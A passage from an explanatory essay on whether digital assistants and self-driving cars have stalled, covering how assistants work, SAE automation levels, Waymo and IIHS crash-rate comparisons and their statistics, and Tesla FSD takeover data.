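# Has AI progress stalled in digital assistants and self-driving cars? The evidence and how to judge it

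## The two technologies and what a claim of stalling means

Digital assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out small tasks when a person speaks to them. Apple released Siri with the iPhone 4s in 2011, and Amazon followed with Alexa, which was made for the home rather than the phone. Self-driving cars use sensors and software to do some or all of a driver's work. The two best-known companies in the United States are Waymo and Tesla. Waymo started in 2009 as a Google project and now runs taxis without human drivers. Tesla sells a driver-assistance package to owners of its cars and has more recently started its own taxi service.

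Many people first encountered AI through digital assistants and self-driving cars, and were disappointed. People often argue that AI has stalled because Siri still gets things wrong and their cars still can't drive themselves. But progress on these products could have stalled even if AI as a whole has kept improving. It is hard to tell without knowing how the products work and what "stalled" would mean.

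### Two kinds of assistant

A command-based assistant, such as the early Siri or Alexa, first turns speech into text. It then matches the text to one of a fixed list of intents, or kinds of request, and picks out the details, called slots. Finally, it runs code that a programmer wrote in advance for that intent. *Snips Voice Platform* (2018), a paper on a toolkit for building such assistants, gives the example of an intent named SwitchLightOn, with a slot for the room. If someone asks to turn on the kitchen light, the software extracts SwitchLightOn and "kitchen", and the light comes on.

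Alexa worked the same way on a much larger scale. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes how Amazon let outside developers add "skills" to it. The developer supplied a list of intents, their slots, some sample sentences, and a web service that received the request and returned text for Alexa to read aloud. The paper compares an intent to a function in a program and its slots to the function's parameters. Alexa matched requests to intents partly by fixed rules compiled from the sample sentences and partly by statistical methods.

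Users could phrase a request in different ways, but Alexa could only perform a fixed list of actions. A better statistical model could recognise more ways of asking for a horoscope, but it couldn't make Alexa do something for which nobody had written an intent. Alexa therefore grew by adding skills, reaching more than 25,000 by November 2017. Each skill ran in its own sandbox, so once a user had opened one, they couldn't use Alexa's built-in functions until it closed. Alexa also couldn't handle a request that needed two skills at once.

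Kumar and colleagues say explicitly that Amazon's engineers chose this simple format partly so that they could swap in far more complex models later without breaking anything. But any new model still had to output an intent and some slots, so users might notice little from years of real improvement in speech recognition beyond fewer misheard words.

A language-model assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa+ or Apple's Siri AI (released with iOS 27 in September 2026), runs on a model trained on large amounts of text. In broad outline, the model receives the speaker's words and the earlier conversation and generates a continuation, which can include a reply to the speaker or an instruction to a software tool such as a calendar. The tool runs and returns its result to the model as text, and the model can then call another tool or reply with a question. Developers don't have to write an intent for "move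 my dentist to whichever afternoon is free that week", because the model can combine the calendar's basic functions if it has access to them.

An assistant built on a language model also fails differently. A command-based assistant that found no match usually apologised or fell back on a web search. A language model can give a fluent but false answer or book the wrong date, and a request that works today may fail tomorrow. Its reliability therefore matters at least as much as the range of requests it can handle, which was mostly what people complained about with the older assistants.

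### The levels of driving automation

Self-driving cars have a standard vocabulary, a six-level scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued in 2014 and last revised in 2021. The table is based on PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout that reproduces SAE's chart.

| Level | What the feature does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
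| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Drives and supervises constantly | Lane centring with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Takes over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | Drives, under limited conditions | Never has to take over | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Never has to take over | None exists yet |

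The big step is from Level 2 to Level 3. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes every level up to 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor", and Levels 4 and 5 as "System Drives, You Ride".

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to whichever driving feature is switched on, based on the roles that the design gives to the human and the software. People often read the level as a score, but it doesn't measure how well either of them performs. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. A Level 2 system could become ten times better and stay at Level 2 for as long as its maker requires someone to watch the road, while a shuttle that circles one car park at walking pace with nobody aboard would be Level 4. The fact that a system is still at Level 2 therefore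 shows who is responsible for the driving, but isn't by itself evidence that the driving has stopped getting better.

Tesla's support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes a car that changes lanes, handles junctions and makes turns "almost anywhere", but adds that none of this makes the car autonomous. According to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, the system remains Level 2 even for those owners. Tesla added the word "Supervised" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). In Europe, the company now calls the product Tesla Assisted Driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, attributes that change to German objections.

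Waymo's taxis are Level 4, which means they do all the driving without human supervision, but only inside an operating domain (the places, roads and weather in which they may run).

A supervised Tesla and a Waymo with an empty driver's seat therefore produce different kinds of evidence. When a Tesla trip ends safely, either the software drove well or the person caught its mistake, and a crash count can't separate the two. The count can only show how the car and an attentive driver do together. Counting disengagements (the moments when the person takes over) can show how often the software needs help. Waymo's rider-only miles, which have no human driver in the car, come much closer to measuring the software alone. But they measure it only within the operating domain, so a good record in Phoenix doesn't show how well the car would drive on a snowy country road. Progress would mean fewer takeovers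 for the Tesla, and for Waymo a larger domain with no more crashes per mile.

Even the name "Tesla" is ambiguous now, because the company also runs robotaxis, some of them two-seat Cybercabs with no steering wheel or pedals. In December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total mixed supervised and unsupervised driving.

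### Why both became examples of disappointment

Siri's trouble began when Apple's head of marketing promised that it would be amazing "right out of the box". Five years later, The Ringer (2016) put early Siri's accuracy at about two answers in three, with a surprising number of questions ending in a page of Google results.

By 2019 some of the field's pioneers were complaining. *Signs of progress for AI, but when will it become truly essential?* (SiliconANGLE, 2019) reported a conference talk in which Adam Cheyer, who co-created Siri, said that billions of requests a day went through assistants, "but it's not important". It also described how Cathy Pearl, who worked on conversation design at Google, asked an assistant when her local library was open the next day and got a list of the top-rated libraries in her area. The article blamed a bias towards popular websites, but the assistant could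 have given the same answer if it had mistaken her question for a request to find a library. Two months later, in *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019), Boris Katz, whose research helped lead to virtual assistants, argued that the AI techniques of the day weren't enough to make Siri or Alexa truly smart.

Driverless cars repeatedly failed to arrive by their promised dates. Vanian (2021) recalled in *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter* that in 2016 people had expected such cars to carry them between downtown offices and suburban homes. Five years later, companies were still testing them in a limited number of cities.

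The bad reputation set in even though Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix around the same time, in 2020. People elsewhere couldn't use that service, and the automation in cars that ordinary buyers can get is still mostly Level 2. Most people's impression of self-driving therefore comes from systems that require the driver to keep watching the road.

### The product claim and the general claim

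"Siri and self-driving cars have stalled" can mean that these products stopped improving (the product claim) or that their record shows AI as a whole has stopped improving (the general claim). People move from the first claim to the second without noticing, but the inference also assumes that the products contained the best AI of their day and would have improved if AI had.

For command-based assistants that premise is weak. They could handle only the intents on their list, and a breakthrough elsewhere couldn't change that until somebody rebuilt the product. Vanian's article found self-driving cars still in their infancy, but it also reported that transformers, a newer kind of neural network, were making computers better at handling human language. It quoted the computer scientist Michael Littman on machine vision: "It's like literally working better." Katz's verdict concerned the techniques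 of 2019, so even if it was entirely correct, it doesn't settle anything about later ones.

Still, the people who make the general claim have a point. Laboratory scores can rise without anything useful reaching the public. A kitchen or a busy junction is a harder test than a test set, because odd cases keep turning up and nobody has removed them. If AI were improving quickly but digital assistants and self-driving cars never got better, that would be puzzling. These products are decent evidence about whether AI works dependably in ordinary life, but much weaker evidence about what the best systems can do.

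### Five terms

A plateau is a period in which a specific system stops improving on a specific measure even though people are still working on it. A typist who practises every day but stays at 60 words a minute for a year is on a plateau. The term doesn't apply if the typist has stopped practising, or if a product's maker has moved its engineers to other work.

Capability is what a system can do under given conditions, whether or not its developer offers it to anyone. A family car may be able to reach 120 miles an hour even if its owner never drives faster than 70.

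Reliability is how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task. If a voice assistant sets the kitchen timer correctly 19 times out of 20, its reliability on that task is 95%. Reliability is lower for tasks with several steps that must all succeed. If an errand has five steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, the whole errand succeeds only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Much of the irritation with assistants comes from tasks they can do but don't do reliably.

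A capability gap is a shortfall that remains even with the best available system, access and time. For example, even the best forecast on Monday can't give the exact minute when rain will start on Saturday. In driving, the gap is Level 5. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), states that Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist.

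A deployment gap is the difference between what existing systems can do and what people are offered. For example, Siri AI works, but someone with an older iPhone can't use it because it is available only on newer Apple devices (Christoffel, 2026, *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only*).

Deployment gaps and capability gaps can be hard to tell apart. If a town without driverless taxis has streets and weather much like Phoenix's, it is probably waiting for permits, cars and money, which is a deployment gap. If the town spends four months a year under snow that the software can't handle, at least part of the gap is capability.

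### What a claim must name

Evidence can't decide whether something has stalled until the claim names five things:

- The system, down to the version and the hardware. "Siri" covers two very different programs.
- The task. Setting a timer and planning a journey may improve at different rates.
- The conditions, such as a quiet room or a city street in the rain.
- The measure, including what counts as success and what the result is compared with.
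- The dates at both ends.

The IIHS study is a good model because it is specific enough for a sceptic to challenge. It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers on public roads in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It measures crashes per mile, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. A sceptic could question, for instance, how the researchers judged which crashes met that standard.

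"Siri hasn't improved in ten years" names a system, loosely, and a span of time. A version that somebody could test might run:

> Siri as Apple shipped it in September 2026, running on a supported iPhone, does not complete a larger share of everyday requests correctly than Siri as Apple shipped it in September 2016. The test gives both versions the same 125 requests, ten times each, in American English and in a quiet room.

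The number comes from a trial by the technology writer David Pogue, who gave the new Siri 125 requests when it launched. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) describes the trial. The ten repeats are there to measure reliability, since a single pass through such a list mostly measures capability.

The result depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses. A list of the commands Siri supported in 2016 would hide most of what is new, while a list drawn from Apple's 2026 advertising would strongly favor the new version. If each version tried 125 separate requests once and got about two-thirds of them right, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 12 percentage points between them (the usual 95% range), though giving both versions the same requests narrows that. Nobody can now run the Siri of 2016, because it depended on Apple's servers, so a tester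 would need scores recorded at the time, on questions that can be asked again.

Comparing scores from only two dates also can't reveal a plateau between them. Siri might have stayed the same from 2016 to 2025 and then improved sharply when Apple replaced its underlying software, an overhaul that took longer than expected, according to Christoffel (2026) in *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. A comparison of 2016 with 2026 would show the improvement but miss the nine flat years before it. Detecting those years would require a score for roughly every year in between.

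## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Driverless car crashes are fairly easy to count, because a federal rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report them to NHTSA since 2021. Estimating how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same streets is much harder. Researchers call this estimate the human benchmark, and most of the disagreement about whether driverless cars are safe is about how to calculate it.

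Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo because it is the only large American operator that publishes, in any detail, the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo runs a public web page, its Safety Impact hub, that compares its cars with people. It builds the benchmark for injury crashes in five steps:

1. Take police crash records and estimates of miles driven for the counties where Waymo operates. A national average would mislead, because the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.
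2. Keep only passenger vehicles and the kinds of road the taxis mostly use, which leaves out freeways.
3. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the rate per vehicle was 3.3. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing it with the 1.9 would make it look almost twice as bad as it is.
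4. Add the crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. The recorded number is then only 68% of the real one, and dividing by 0.68 raises it by 47%.
5. Give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. People order taxis mainly in dense districts, where everybody crashes more. As Waymo (2025) explained in its release notes, this step raised the injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles when the company added it in October 2024.

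Waymo's crash data also has to be filtered before it can be compared with data on human drivers. For years the federal order covered any contact that caused damage, and in 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. Police records contain few collisions that minor. The hub therefore compares only crashes in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off, and it leaves out cases where the Waymo was legally parked or nothing touched it.

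Steps 4 and 5 both make human drivers look worse, but they account for only part of Waymo's advantage. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's current 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Without the neighbourhood weighting as well, it would be about 66%, assuming the weighting has the same effect as in 2024. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, with no correction for underreporting.

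People crash more late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Neither side of the comparison includes much driving in snow, because none of Waymo's cities gets much of it.

### What Waymo reports

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles. Compared with the benchmark for human drivers, they had 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

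The hub gives both the number and the percentage of crashes avoided, which is enough to calculate the raw counts. If the 841 injury crashes avoided are 82.12% of the expected total, human drivers would have had about 1,024 and Waymo had 183. The same calculation for serious injuries and deaths gives about 58 expected and three actual.

The gap between Waymo and human drivers varies a lot by place and type of crash. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco but only 65% below it in Los Angeles. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

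The hub's methods come from papers in scientific journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo's rate of injury crashes at junctions was 96% lower than the human benchmark. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data after allowing for chance, was 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do worse than people by a statistically significant margin in any of the 11 types, but this is weak reassurance for the rare types, which had too few crashes to show much either way.

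### The independent count

The IIHS study mentioned earlier, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), is independent of Waymo. The researchers used police records of human crashes without adjusting them for unreported crashes, and asked which of the driverless cars' crashes would have ended up in such records.

The study began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The study then excluded any that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or didn't count as crashes (in one, a car scraped its underside turning into a car park). It also excluded two with no usable description, which left 736.

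Based on the crash descriptions, the paper counts 159 of these crashes, or 22%, as ones where a reasonable person would or might have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. Waymo accounted for 89 of the 159, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval, 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

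This method depends on three people's judgement of short accounts that the companies wrote themselves. But Teoh and colleagues made the assumption less favourable to Waymo by counting every "maybe" as a crash that the police would have heard about. They also checked their answers against signs of police involvement in the federal data, and found such signs in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar written standard and put the reportable share at 27%.

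The results by city look erratic at first:

| City | Waymo's driverless crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9, so it means very little.

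Waymo's hub shows its best injury result in San Francisco, but IIHS found a much smaller gap between Waymo and human drivers there. At least two things lower the human crash rate in the IIHS comparison. California police data miss many crashes that only damage property, as Waymo points out, and the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while the taxis worked mainly in the dense city. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures put Waymo 76% below human drivers in San Francisco. In Phoenix, the human rate may be inflated because Arizona's police records include crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

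### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

Injury crashes are common enough to compare. Deaths are much rarer, and a fleet can drive a long way without one purely by luck.

Suppose a fleet's true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, and crashes happen independently. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a fleet has had no fatal crash in n miles, its true rate is probably below 3/n, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound.

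In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used this reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles without a single death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but it would pass this test only if there had been no deaths over those miles.

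Progress in self-driving cars hasn't stalled, at least on the published data. Waymo's 275 million miles are evidence of this only if nobody dies, and Waymo's safety hub groups deaths with serious injuries instead of listing them separately. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

RAND's figure isn't quite the right comparison either, because it covers all American roads and counts people killed. Teoh and colleagues counted the vehicles involved in fatal crashes on ordinary streets around Waymo's cities, and found 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that driverless cars do better. They found no fatal crash involving any Level 4 car through 2024, but Waymo had driven only 50 million miles without a driver by then. Human drivers would have averaged 1.1 fatal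 crashes over that distance and had none about a third of the time, so the clean record was encouraging but very weak evidence that driverless cars are safer.

Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo had been in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, so at most three were fatal, unless some are missing because the company hadn't yet obtained the police reports. If Waymo were no better than human drivers, it would have had three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, two or fewer 6% of the time, and one or none 2% of the time. Its record therefore meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance only if no more than one of the crashes was fatal.

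The evidence for serious injuries and deaths together is far stronger, with three such crashes against an expected 58. A car that avoids nearly all of the worst crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones. Waymo also cites a simulation of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence makes a lower death rate plausible, but the road data haven't yet proved one.

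### Has the injury figure reached a plateau?

In December 2023, when Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million miles, the company reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In 2026, after 271 million miles, it reports 82% fewer. Taken alone, these figures show no improvement relative to human drivers in two and a half years.

The starting figure of 85% is less reliable than it looks. It comes from an early version of a paper, and Jang gives 80% as the journal version's result for the same 7.1 million miles. The Washington Times (2024) then reported 73% when the safety hub opened that September.

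| Data through | Rider-only miles | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, early version | 7.1 million | 85% |
| 2023, journal version | 7.1 million | 80% |
| June 2024 | More than 20 million | 73% |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 81.7% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 81.9% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82.1% |

Any trend across these rows partly reflects changes in method. In October 2024 Waymo added the neighbourhood weighting, which raised the injury benchmark by 29%. That alone would turn a 73% reduction into a 79% reduction, with no change in the driving. At the same time, Waymo began to count injuries of unknown severity, which raised its own crash count.

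The mix of cities has changed as well. Waymo drove only 140,000 miles without a driver in Los Angeles in 2023, but the city now accounts for a quarter of its total mileage and is where its advantage is smallest. Without Los Angeles, the June 2026 reduction would be 85%. Roads that are harder for everyone have a limited effect on the reduction, because they also raise the human benchmark. Atlanta, which Waymo (2026) first included in its June update, has a human crash rate almost as high as San Francisco's, and Waymo's reduction there is 87%.

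Every row in the table also averages over all the miles since the service began, which hides recent changes. If Waymo had halved its injury-crash rate on 1 January 2026, the headline figure for June would have risen by only two or three points.

Subtracting one release from the next avoids this problem. Waymo's figures through December 2025 imply 122 injury crashes in four cities. Subtracting those from the June total, along with Atlanta's seven because the December figures didn't cover Atlanta, gives 54 for the first half of 2026. The same method works for the other outcomes.

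| Four cities, excluding Atlanta | Through December 2025 (170.7 million miles) | January to June 2026 (92.0 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 122 (0.71 per million miles) | 54 (0.59 per million miles) |
| Airbag crashes | 48 (0.28 per million miles) | 30 (0.33 per million miles) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0 |

The injury rate fell by about 18%, and it fell in each of the four cities. Using the June benchmarks for both periods, Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers through December and 84% fewer in the following six months. Chance could explain the drop, because with so few crashes, a difference that large would appear about one time in four even if the cars hadn't changed. The 84% could be anywhere from 80% to 88%. Airbag crashes became slightly more frequent, which could also be chance. The zero in the last row may rise because police reports arrive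 late.

In Waymo's March 2026 figures, the rate of injury crashes in the same four cities fell from 0.65 per million miles in January–March to 0.53 in April–June. The drop suggests improvement, but the second rate is based on only 25 crashes.

The IIHS figures have the same problem. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell by about a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 rate was based on only 16 crashes. Teoh and colleagues cautiously concluded that Waymo was "maintaining a level of safety" while its technology changed and its territory grew.

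The evidence shows that driverless cars' crash rate stayed far below the human rate while the cars drove many more miles in more places, which counts as progress by the standard set out earlier for Level 4 cars. It doesn't establish whether the crash rate per mile has recently improved or plateaued.

The percentage may also flatten because other vehicles often hit driverless cars from behind, which has little to do with the cars' software. Nearly half of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were rear-end collisions. The hub doesn't show which vehicle hit the other, but in the IIHS data Waymo's car was in front in 13 of 15 such crashes between two vehicles. Jang found a similar imbalance across all the companies' driverless cars. In the more severe rear-end crashes, they hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

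As Waymo prevents more of the crashes it can control, other people's mistakes, such as rear-ending a car stopped at a red light, account for a larger share of those that remain. This makes further reductions harder. Waymo's driving style might still play a part, since abrupt braking makes a rear-end crash more likely. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

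### Objections to the record

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that some safety advocates considered Waymo's published figures for those miles incomplete. Their doubts and other people's are best considered one at a time, because some are much stronger than others.

**Waymo's staff wrote the main papers, and the company chooses what goes on the hub.** In June 2025 it stopped displaying police-reported crashes there, a measure on which its results had always looked less impressive (48% fewer crashes than human drivers in the 2024 figures). Waymo cited poor California data on property damage, which is a real problem, and the police-reported figures can still be downloaded.

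The crash data come from reports that federal law requires, and anyone can download the files and repeat the calculations. Two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, examined the data closely in 2024, and their questions led to some of that October's changes. The IIHS study is the best answer to this objection, though it isn't completely independent of Waymo. It relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and two of its authors had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. But Waymo would have to report more than five times its true mileage for an 82% reduction to appear where none existed.

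**The software keeps changing.** Bryan Reimer, who studies driving and automation at MIT, objects to pooling miles from different versions of the software as if they were all the same driver. The average could look good even if one update made the driving worse. Waymo replies that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to compare for each version, that studies of automatic braking also pool different versions, and that it tests every release separately before using it.

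Reimer is right about what the pooled figure can't show, but how much this matters depends on the outcome. The human benchmark for serious injuries is 0.21 per million miles, so a new software version would need to drive about 14 million miles without one before the data could show that it beats human drivers. At the spring 2026 pace of nearly 4 million miles a week, that takes less than a month. Showing the same for deaths would take about eight months with no fatal crash. Waymo may well have changed the software again by then, so road data will probably never show that the current version has a lower death rate than human drivers.

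Waymo's cars can request information from a remote human agent when they can't interpret a situation. The crash rate therefore describes the whole service, including its staff, not just the software. Passengers and pedestrians have no reason to care about the difference, but it matters when using the crash rate to judge how good AI has become, because the rate could hold steady while the cars need more or less help.

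**Many of the driverless cars are empty**, so they have no passengers to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Jang found that among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

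Jang compared the severity of crashes, not their frequency, so this result doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's overall advantage disappears. Waymo's best reply is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars somewhat exaggerate the reduction in injury crashes, but they can't explain the reduction in airbag crashes.

**The average human driver is a low standard for safety** because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. Teoh and colleagues note that a car that beats this benchmark is safer than actual human driving, but not necessarily "safe". Nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

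Insurance records give better evidence on whether older cars explain human drivers' higher crash rates. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's taxis had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models, they had 86% and 90% fewer, so the age of the cars explains only a small part of the difference.

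An average crash rate can hide conditions in which driverless cars do worse. Jang cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding which found that automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident than human drivers in most matched situations, but over five times the odds at dawn and dusk. Their data combined driverless cars with supervised ones and with ordinary driver assistance, so the finding may not apply to Waymo. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but taxis may drive more at night, and we can't tell whether that explains the difference without mileage by hour.

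### Tesla, Zoox, Cruise and the Chinese fleets

Waymo's results do not carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Chen and Shladover, compared Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. The comparison was tentative because Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

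Of the 736 crashes that IIHS screened, 53 involved Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and police might have heard about ten of those. None of the ten happened during driverless operation, and Zoox hasn't published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Ten crashes would be more than twice the human rate over one million miles, but a quarter of it over ten million.

Because mileage data was missing, Jang compared only the types of crashes that driverless cars and people have. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across traffic made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of people's. This method can include every company, though 79% of the driverless crashes in the sample were Waymo's. It can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

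*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports about 1.5 million miles per minor collision for Tesla's supervised system, against 0.23 million for the average driver. That is 85% fewer collisions per mile, similar to Waymo's result, but it measures the software and a watchful driver together. The average driver also has an older car than the typical Tesla owner. The paper suggests that a fairer test would compare the system with manually driven Teslas that have their ordinary safety features switched on.

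The 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced may not all have been driverless. If only half were, dividing the robotaxis' driverless crashes by the full total would make their crash rate look half as high as it is.

Chinese companies also run large driverless taxi fleets, such as Baidu's Apollo Go. NHTSA's order doesn't cover their crashes on Chinese roads, so the American comparisons don't include them. A similar comparison for China would need the companies' crash reports, their driverless mileage in each city, and a benchmark for human drivers on the same streets. An American benchmark wouldn't work, because human crash rates differ more than threefold even between Phoenix and San Francisco.

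## Driver takeovers, recalls and freeway restrictions

Driver takeovers, requests for remote help, recalls and regulators' orders provide evidence of failures that crash rates leave out, such as when a person has to step in to prevent a crash, or when a car gets stuck or drives somewhere it shouldn't without hitting anything. This evidence is much messier than the crash data.

### How California counted takeovers

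Starting in 2014, California required companies testing autonomous cars on its public roads to report disengagements once a year, along with their mileage and the circumstances of each takeover. The legal definition of a disengagement was narrower than the everyday one, covering only cases where the software detected its own failure or safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

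California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) released the last of these reports in February 2026. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives a total of more than 9 million test miles over 12 months. But the reports leave out the two fleets people ask about most, because companies didn't have to count driving under a deployment permit (Waymo's ordinary taxi service) or with any system below Level 3 (Tesla's Full Self-Driving, or FSD). According to CBT News, Tesla hasn't reported any autonomous test miles in California since 2019.

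Even for the companies that did report, the numbers are hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro is supplying driving software for an Uber robotaxi service. Its software may have become worse, or Nuro may have moved its testing to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner. The two averages aren't enough to tell which. The DMV also warned that the reports weren't designed for comparing companies.

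California abolished the reports in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, companies must now report immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and somebody has to fetch it or drive it away. They must also report hard braking during tests, and takeovers that follow a system malfunction. The malfunction condition should exclude many takeovers made only as a precaution. The first quarterly reports were due by 30 September under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), so it is too early to identify a trend.

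### The volunteer tracker of Tesla's software

Tesla doesn't publish how often owners have to take over from FSD. Most people who quote a figure get it from the FSD Community Tracker, a website that pools volunteers' records of their drives. The volunteers log each problem on the car's screen during the trip and upload the record later (Fortune, July 2025). The site recognises its top contributors every week.

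The tracker counts a takeover as critical if the driver acted to prevent something unsafe, such as an accident, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Correcting a wrong lane or a clumsy merge is non-critical. Lightly tapping the accelerator to speed the car up doesn't count as a disengagement.

The latest figure is about 1,950 miles between critical takeovers for version 14 of the software, as of June 2026. It comes from Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a blogger's analysis of data extracted from the site. Roth also gives a figure for the build with the most data in each major version:

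| Version of FSD | Miles per critical takeover |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 |

The size of the latest improvement depends on which of the last two rows we use. Version 14 went 2.7 times as far as version 13 if we compare the builds with the most data, and 4.9 times as far using the average for all of version 14. Roth calls it a five- to eightfold gain, which is more than these numbers support.

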